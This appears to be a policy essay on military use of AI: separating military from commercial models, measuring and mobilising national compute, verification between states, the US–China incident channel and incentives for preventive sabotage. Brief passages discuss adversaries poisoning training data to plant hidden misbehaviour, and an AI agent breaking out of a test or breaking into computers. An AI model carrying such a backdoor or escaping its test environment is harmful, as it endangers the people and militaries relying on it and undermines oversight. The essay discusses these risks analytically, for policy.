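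The value of the delay depends on the task. Defenders can use a lead of a few months to repair software flaws, as Project Glasswing was meant to do. But a model from last spring can translate intercepted messages or sort reports nearly as well as a current one, and much of what the PLA has asked for is work of that kind.

### Whether to keep military systems separate

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, with Myers West and Whittaker (2024), argues in *Mind the Gap* that governments worry too much about AI helping someone to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and too little about armies' existing use of it for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Reporting thresholds based on computing power do not address these uses, and the paper argues that keeping model weights secret does not either.

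They argue that anyone who releases a commercial model also releases some surveillance capability. Companies train their models on vast amounts of text that includes personal information about civilians, which is also useful for watching people and choosing targets. Attackers can sometimes recover parts of the training data by querying a model, without its weights. Methods for making a model forget a particular record are unreliable, and one line of research found that they can make the deleted record easier to reconstruct.

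Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that a commercial model is dangerous to the army that adopts it. Nobody can fully trace the web pages and human ratings used to train it, so an adversary could plant data that makes the model misbehave in circumstances the adversary chooses. They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial models altogether.

The Chinese evidence supports Khlaaf and colleagues on which uses matter, since the PLA's requests often involve surveillance, data analysis and targeting, but it gives much less support to their claim about personal data. The August 2025 tender was for a model that could translate, extract information and analyse flight paths, and those skills come from general training. An army would supply its own intercepts and photographs. Removing every civilian's name from the training data would protect privacy,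 but the model would still read intelligence reports just as well. The Israeli targeting systems Lavender and Gospel, their main example of harm, are also not general-purpose models of this kind, as they acknowledge.

Their security argument is stronger, and Unit 96941 acted on a version of it when it isolated its network to keep classified material away from outside models. Running a commercial model on an isolated network stops secrets from leaking to the supplier, but it does not remove a flaw that someone planted during training. A model distilled from GPT-3.5 may also inherit GPT-3.5's errors. Avoiding these problems would require training a model from scratch on data that the army has checked. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that even this would be enough, because a military model would still make mistakes and could reveal its training data to anyone able to question it.

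The main drawback of separation is that an army would give up the best models. Bowne (2023) points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* that commercial firms fund and develop most AI. A defence ministry that built its own models would have to match their spending or accept less advanced ones. Dotterrer's Modern War Institute essay was not written as a reply to Khlaaf, but its argument also counts against separation. If ideas spread within weeks and rivals can download nearly the same models, the advantage goes to whoever fields them fastest, and an army that waited for its own model would fall behind. He cites a Department of Defense directive to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

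That reply is convincing for office work, translation and much of cyber defence, where general ability matters and people can catch many of the errors. It is less convincing for choosing targets, where a mistake can kill civilians. A narrow model trained for one kind of image may also do that job better than a general one, so separation may sacrifice little capability there. Thirty days is also very little time to look for behaviour that an adversary has deliberately hidden. An army could reasonably use commercial models for the first kind of work and insist on traceable ones for targeting, though it would have to keep the two apart in platforms like Maven, where a report summary can become the first step towards a strike.

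## Measuring and verifying national computing capacity

The PLA can download a Chinese open-weight model in an afternoon, but it still needs computers to run the model. Computing hardware is the hardest AI input to copy or hide, so it is the best candidate for the role that fissile material plays in nuclear control. The Modern War Institute essay points out that the physics of fission has been textbook knowledge for nearly a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because the material stayed scarce. AI methods also spread freely, so the ability to use them depends heavily on access to hardware.

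The comparison with uranium has limits. Anyone with money can buy most AI chips, and running a model doesn't use them up. The amount of computing needed for a given level of performance also keeps falling, by a factor of about three each year according to the essay. If the same were true of uranium, the 28 kilograms needed for a bomb would shrink to about 9 after one year and 3 after two, and any limit inspectors enforced would soon be too generous.

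### Two proposed measures

Pruet and colleagues suggest two simple numbers that governments could track:

- **National Inference Compute** is the sustained rate at which a country can deliver model output at a given quality. The natural unit is tokens per second. Quality has to be fixed because the same chip produces far more text from a small model than from a large one.
- **Compute Mobilization Latency** is the time from a policy decision to harness computing for a national purpose until the capacity is online. It is the conversion time of a data centre.

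They want the latency figure because a raw total can be misleading. In a crisis, a country with a lot of computing scattered among advertisers, banks and software firms may benefit less from it than a rival does from a smaller amount already tied to its armed forces.

The proposal gives no values for either measure. Unlike breakout time, latency has no fixed target, so a country's latency for fifty thousand chips differs from its latency for a million. The benefit of the computing is also uncertain. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a nation with ten times its adversary's capacity would make discoveries decisively faster, but they do not claim to know.

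### How much computing each country has

Chips differ in computing power, so the research organisation Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure is based on manufacturers' specifications, but actual performance varies with the task.

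By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An estimated 12 to 16 million of these were in operation, allowing for the weeks or months a cloud company needs to install a delivery.

In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) puts the American share of high-end AI computing at roughly three-quarters and China's at 15 percent. Those figures are second-hand, but ownership data support the American one. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, the United States had about 12 million and China about 2.4 million. These shares reflect who controls the computing rather than where it is located, since some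 American-owned machines are abroad and Chinese firms rent some capacity overseas.

Other indicators are less lopsided. The Modern War Institute essay reports that the United States has over four thousand data centres and China roughly four hundred, but China has more than twice the electricity generating capacity and is adding to it fifteen times faster. A ship or forward base with a jammed connection cannot use a data centre in Virginia, as the essay also notes, so the national total is nearly irrelevant to computing done there.

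### What the United States could mobilise in 30 and 180 days

Suppose that Washington wants to run frontier models on secret military work, using machines that companies already own. The usable capacity is then

operating capacity × share whose owners the government can reach × share in accredited sites × share it can take from present users

Accredited here means approved for secret data. The table works this through, in H100-equivalents, and marks what is published and what is assumed.

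| Step | Basis | 30 days | 180 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World capacity in operation | published estimate, upper end | 16 million | 16 million |
| American share, 75% | published, second-hand | 12 million | 12 million |
| Owners the government can reach (61%, then 71%, of the world total) | published shares; reach assumed | 9.8 million | 11.4 million |
| Accredited sites (2%, then 10%) | assumed | 195,000 | 1.14 million |
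| Taken from present users (25%, then 50%) | assumed | 49,000 | 570,000 |
| Output at 100 tokens a second each | assumed | 4.9 million tokens a second | 57 million tokens a second |

If all 12 million American units ran a frontier model, National Inference Compute would be about 1.2 billion tokens a second. On these assumptions, the military could use 0.4 percent of that after one month and a little under 5 percent after six.

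The calculation counts computing by owner because cloud firms hold virtually all of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Four of the five big owners rent out computing. Meta, with about 10 percent of the world total, mostly uses its own, and it could argue that the Defense Production Act does not oblige it to supply a service it does not sell. The calculation leaves Meta out at 30 days and includes it at 180 days. It also assumes that the five companies' share of running chips matches their share of chips owned.

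The accreditation figures of 2 and 10 percent are guesses. The little evidence available suggests caution, since the Pentagon needed 220 days just to change suppliers on already approved systems.

**Existing load.** Companies have little spare capacity, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly half its capacity in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve customers. A lab with a similar split could therefore suspend research and training and give up about half its machines without cutting off any customers. The calculation assumes that it gives up half of those machines in the first month.

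Pruet and colleagues estimate that more than five million American AI chips could in one day produce several times the text of all books ever written. If there are 130 million books of 100,000 tokens each, and "several" means three, each chip produces about 90 tokens a second. A figure of 100 tokens a second is therefore the right order of magnitude, though the rate could be several times higher or lower depending on the model's size.

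Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters to the 30-day result of 49,000.

| Assumption changed | Range tried | Capacity at 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World capacity in operation | 12 to 16 million | 37,000 to 49,000 |
| Owners reached | Google refuses, or Meta joins | 29,000 to 57,000 |
| Share taken from present users | 10% to 50% | 20,000 to 98,000 |
| Share in accredited sites | 0.5% to 10% | 12,000 to 244,000 |

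The accreditation requirement affects the result most. The ranges are judgements, but this conclusion doesn't depend on them much, because dropping the requirement raises the 30-day figure fiftyfold, to about 2.4 million. Some military work could be done without accreditation, such as searching published software for flaws, which needs no secret data until someone finds a flaw.

The table also assumes that the stock of chips stays at its December 2025 level. World capacity roughly tripled during that year, and at that pace it would grow by a factor of 3^(180/365), or about 1.7, in 180 days. New machines have no customers to displace and could go straight into a secure building, so a government with six months' notice would probably start with them. Commercial deals can transfer more capacity when security is not an obstacle. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre,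 about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is six times the 30-day estimate.

China would need to mobilise only about 2 percent of its stock in a month to match the American 49,000. A five-to-one lead in total capacity could therefore matter very little at the start of a crisis, which is why latency is worth measuring.

Whether 49,000 is a lot depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the UK institute's hardened network used 73 million tokens over 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 a second. At 4.9 million tokens a second, the military could run about 3,700 such attacks at once. It would run out of worthwhile targets and trained staff well before it ran out of chips. Simulating new materials or weapon designs around the clock could use far more computing capacity.

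### Where observers can tell civilian from military AI

A count of chips does not show what they are for. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, rates how easily one state could tell another's civilian AI from its military AI at four stages of development.

| Stage | Hickey's assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs | data low, algorithms very low, computing low to medium |
| Model capabilities | falls as models become more general, stronger in sensitive fields and harder to assess |
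| System use cases | hardware high, software and the information environment medium |
| Deployment | rises if the two sectors use specialised systems, falls if civilian gains carry over to military ones |

Computing is the easiest input to measure and verify because it leaves physical traces. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has few buyers. Large data centres use a lot of power and water and give off heat that satellites and other sensors can detect. By contrast, a finished model fits in files small enough to steal unnoticed, and the data needed to adapt it for military use may be a tiny fraction of its original training data.

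Even so, computing is rated no higher than "low to medium". An observer has to find the chips, work out whether they run large AI models, determine whether they are training a model or serving one, and then establish who benefits. Hickey thinks the last step is the hardest. Battlefield equipment tends to use rugged, older chips, which makes military use easier to identify, but intelligence analysis and weapons design can run on the same hardware as a bank's software. An inspector would learn more about purpose from the fine-tuning data than from the chips, but only if given access to that data.

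A military system's purpose is easiest to judge from its finished hardware. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea because it would have done little against Russian missiles and was clearly meant to stop Iranian ones. A general-purpose AI model gives no such reassurance, because nothing about it limits which missiles it could help track.

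Hickey proposes a conversion rate for the deployment stage: *y/x*, where *y* is the percentage rise in military capability that results from an *x* percent rise in civilian capability. A rate near 1 means that the two are hard to separate. He judged the rate low in 2024, when armed forces had barely begun to use these models. The Pentagon's use of Claude in Maven suggests the rate has risen since, at least for intelligence work, though nobody has measured it.

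### The "LLM Mirage" objection

Some military AI needs very little computing power. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy wrongly assumes that the danger from AI grows with the computing used to train large language models. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly a fourteenth as powerful as one of the data-centre chips under export control. A Chinese-made dataset called Zhousidun is designed to train software to identify the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. A register of large data centres would not detect the Ukrainian models or the Zhousidun dataset.

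Gupta and Reddie also think limits on computing are politically weak. The Commerce Department published rules on the worldwide spread of advanced chips and models in January 2025, and announced within four months that it would rescind them, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. That December the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Gupta and Reddie think the rules were easy to bargain away because nobody had defined the harm they were meant to prevent.

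An alternative proposal is to regulate what a system can do. AI would count as weaponised if someone intends to use it to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or if it could be used that way immediately or after trivial changes. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find tanks would not qualify. Examiners would test whether various combinations of data, algorithms and hardware could perform specific dangerous tasks, such as recognising targets through a degraded sensor. If a cheap cluster was enough for such a task, the government would lower its export thresholds to match.

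The objection refutes any claim that computing is to military AI what uranium is to bombs, because an army can make a deadly drone without a data centre. It is weaker against the narrower claim that computing limits what a country can do with frontier models. A Jetson can guide one drone to one ship, but it cannot run thousands of long cyber operations or read a day's intercepted messages from an entire country. Small models also need sensors, airframes and explosives to do harm, and observers can count those.

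Gupta and Reddie's tests are better suited to a government examining its own companies than to one examining a rival. An examiner can test only a system that someone hands over, and a foreign navy is unlikely to submit its target-recognition software. Chips take up physical space and use electricity, so outsiders may be able to detect them without the owner's cooperation.

### What states could verify about each other

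Arms control usually relies on a physical measurement that both sides accept. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches its answers, but not well enough to settle a dispute between governments.

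Three kinds of check on computing could still tell one state something about another.

**Chip registers.** Each state would declare its advanced chips, with their owners and locations, and inspectors would check the list against sales records and what they found on site. Hickey suggests starting earlier in the supply chain by tracking ASML's chipmaking machines, since a state without them cannot easily make advanced chips in secret. A register could establish total capacity, but missing even 1 percent of American chips would leave 120,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, more than twice the 30-day estimate above. Nor would a register show what the chips were used for, unless their location, such as an army base, indicated military use.

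**Data-centre inspections.** The same missile treaty let inspectors count missiles, read serial numbers and watch the destruction of banned ones. Hickey imagines similar visits to data centres but says the idea needs more work before anyone can judge it. Power consumption would provide a rough check from outside. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. But even for OpenAI, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents around a central estimate of 1.74 million, so power readings alone would leave an error of about a quarter either way. A very large, steady load might suggest training. However, OpenAI divides its capacity between training and serving users, and an inspector who saw computers being used for training could not assume they would still be used that way a few days later.

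With **workload checks**, the operator would keep records of what its chips had run, and inspectors would rerun a sample to verify the records. This could show that nobody had trained a model above an agreed size, or that the model in service was the declared one. Of the three methods, only this one could in principle separate military from civilian use, because inspectors could read the requests. Reading them would expose customers' secrets and the inspected country's war plans, which is the trade-off that led Vaynman and Volpe to place AI in their dead zone. Both governments could probably accept inspectors seeing only totals, but the inspectors could not then tell a million tokens of hospital records from a million tokens of targeting reports.

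States could therefore verify limits on quantity much more easily than limits on purpose. For example, they could agree to cap the largest training runs without asking what any model was for. But a cap tight enough to hold back an army would also hold back civilian users, as restrictions on aircraft held back German airlines in the 1920s.

Hickey also proposes that states test each other's models under a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the agreement that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. Allies might go first. Testing models already on sale would reveal few secrets, since anyone can test them. Each state would choose which military models to submit, and inspectors would struggle to confirm that a weapon ran the model they had tested, because its owner could replace the software after they left.

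Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for arms control on AI. They favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact without requiring either side to give anything up.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have taken a first step of that kind. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

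Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were to continue the dialogue during the Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and another meeting was expected in Miami in December. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the September statements mention counting chips, visiting data centres or setting any limits.

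The incident channel is the more concrete of the two measures, but the governments have not yet decided when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such general federal rule, only voluntary sharing and state laws, so the US government might learn from China that an American agent had attacked a Chinese network.

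The channel could still be valuable. An agent that breaks out of a test can look exactly like a state's cyberattack, and a quick, credible explanation might prevent retaliation. The channel would be much less useful after a deliberate attack, because the attacker would have every reason to give the same explanation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September result may already be near the most that relations allow, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

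### Gradual gains, abrupt gains and the incentive to attack first

Pruet and colleagues consider two rival states, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can keep racing or agree to maintain rough parity. The lagging state can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI before it matters. The lagging state's best choice depends on how AI capability responds to extra resources.

If AI improves gradually as computing capacity grows, the trailing state falls a little further behind each year and has time to adapt, so attacking would harm it more than waiting. If capability instead jumps at some threshold and gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may mean permanent defeat, and attacking can seem less harmful than waiting.

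A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Let *p* be the chance that the leader gains its advantage if left alone, *q* the chance that an attack would prevent this, *L* the loss to the weaker state if it happens, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking pays only if

p × q × L > C

The values in this example are invented, with *q* = 0.5 and *C* = 20 throughout. If gains are gradual, the leader is almost certain to pull ahead but the harm is modest (*p* = 0.9, *L* = 10). The left side is then 4.5, which is below *C*, so the weaker state waits. If gains are abrupt (*p* = 0.6, *L* = 100), the left side is 30, so the weaker state attacks even though the leader is less likely to pull ahead.

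Smooth progress can also produce sudden effects. Pruet and colleagues use the example of a trap in a military campaign, a move that looks attractive until its consequences appear several decisions later. If they appear at the eighth decision, a planner that can see seven steps ahead will always fall into the trap, while one that can see eight will always avoid it. That extra step of foresight may require just a little more computing.

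They place a third possibility between the extremes, "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few narrow fields, such as cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the UK institute's hardened network, where its predecessor had always failed. This was an abrupt gain in one skill but not a decisive advantage over another state. Defenders can use the same models, and open-weight models have been following within months.

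Fujimoto and Benz describe a deterrence proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would use preventive sabotage to stop any state's bid for AI dominance. Each side would need to know when such a bid had begun. Pruet and colleagues observe that a model could make important discoveries inside a small data centre that outsiders can barely see into, so a rival might sabotage an ordinary commercial project or miss a real bid for dominance.

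The case for sabotage also depends on whether it would work. American computing is spread over many sites, and a model can be restored from any surviving copy of its weights, so destroying a few data centres would mostly just delay development. By American estimates, even the strikes on Iran's few enrichment plants delayed a bomb by only months. The limited effect of sabotage keeps *q* low and favours waiting.

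Better measurement could make an attack either less or more likely. A state that trusts an estimate of its rival's mobilisation latency, and finds that it has months to respond, has less reason to act in a panic. But the register that supports the estimate lists where the chips are, so an attacker who had it could use it to choose targets. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana alone held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, perhaps half of all the computing Anthropic used.
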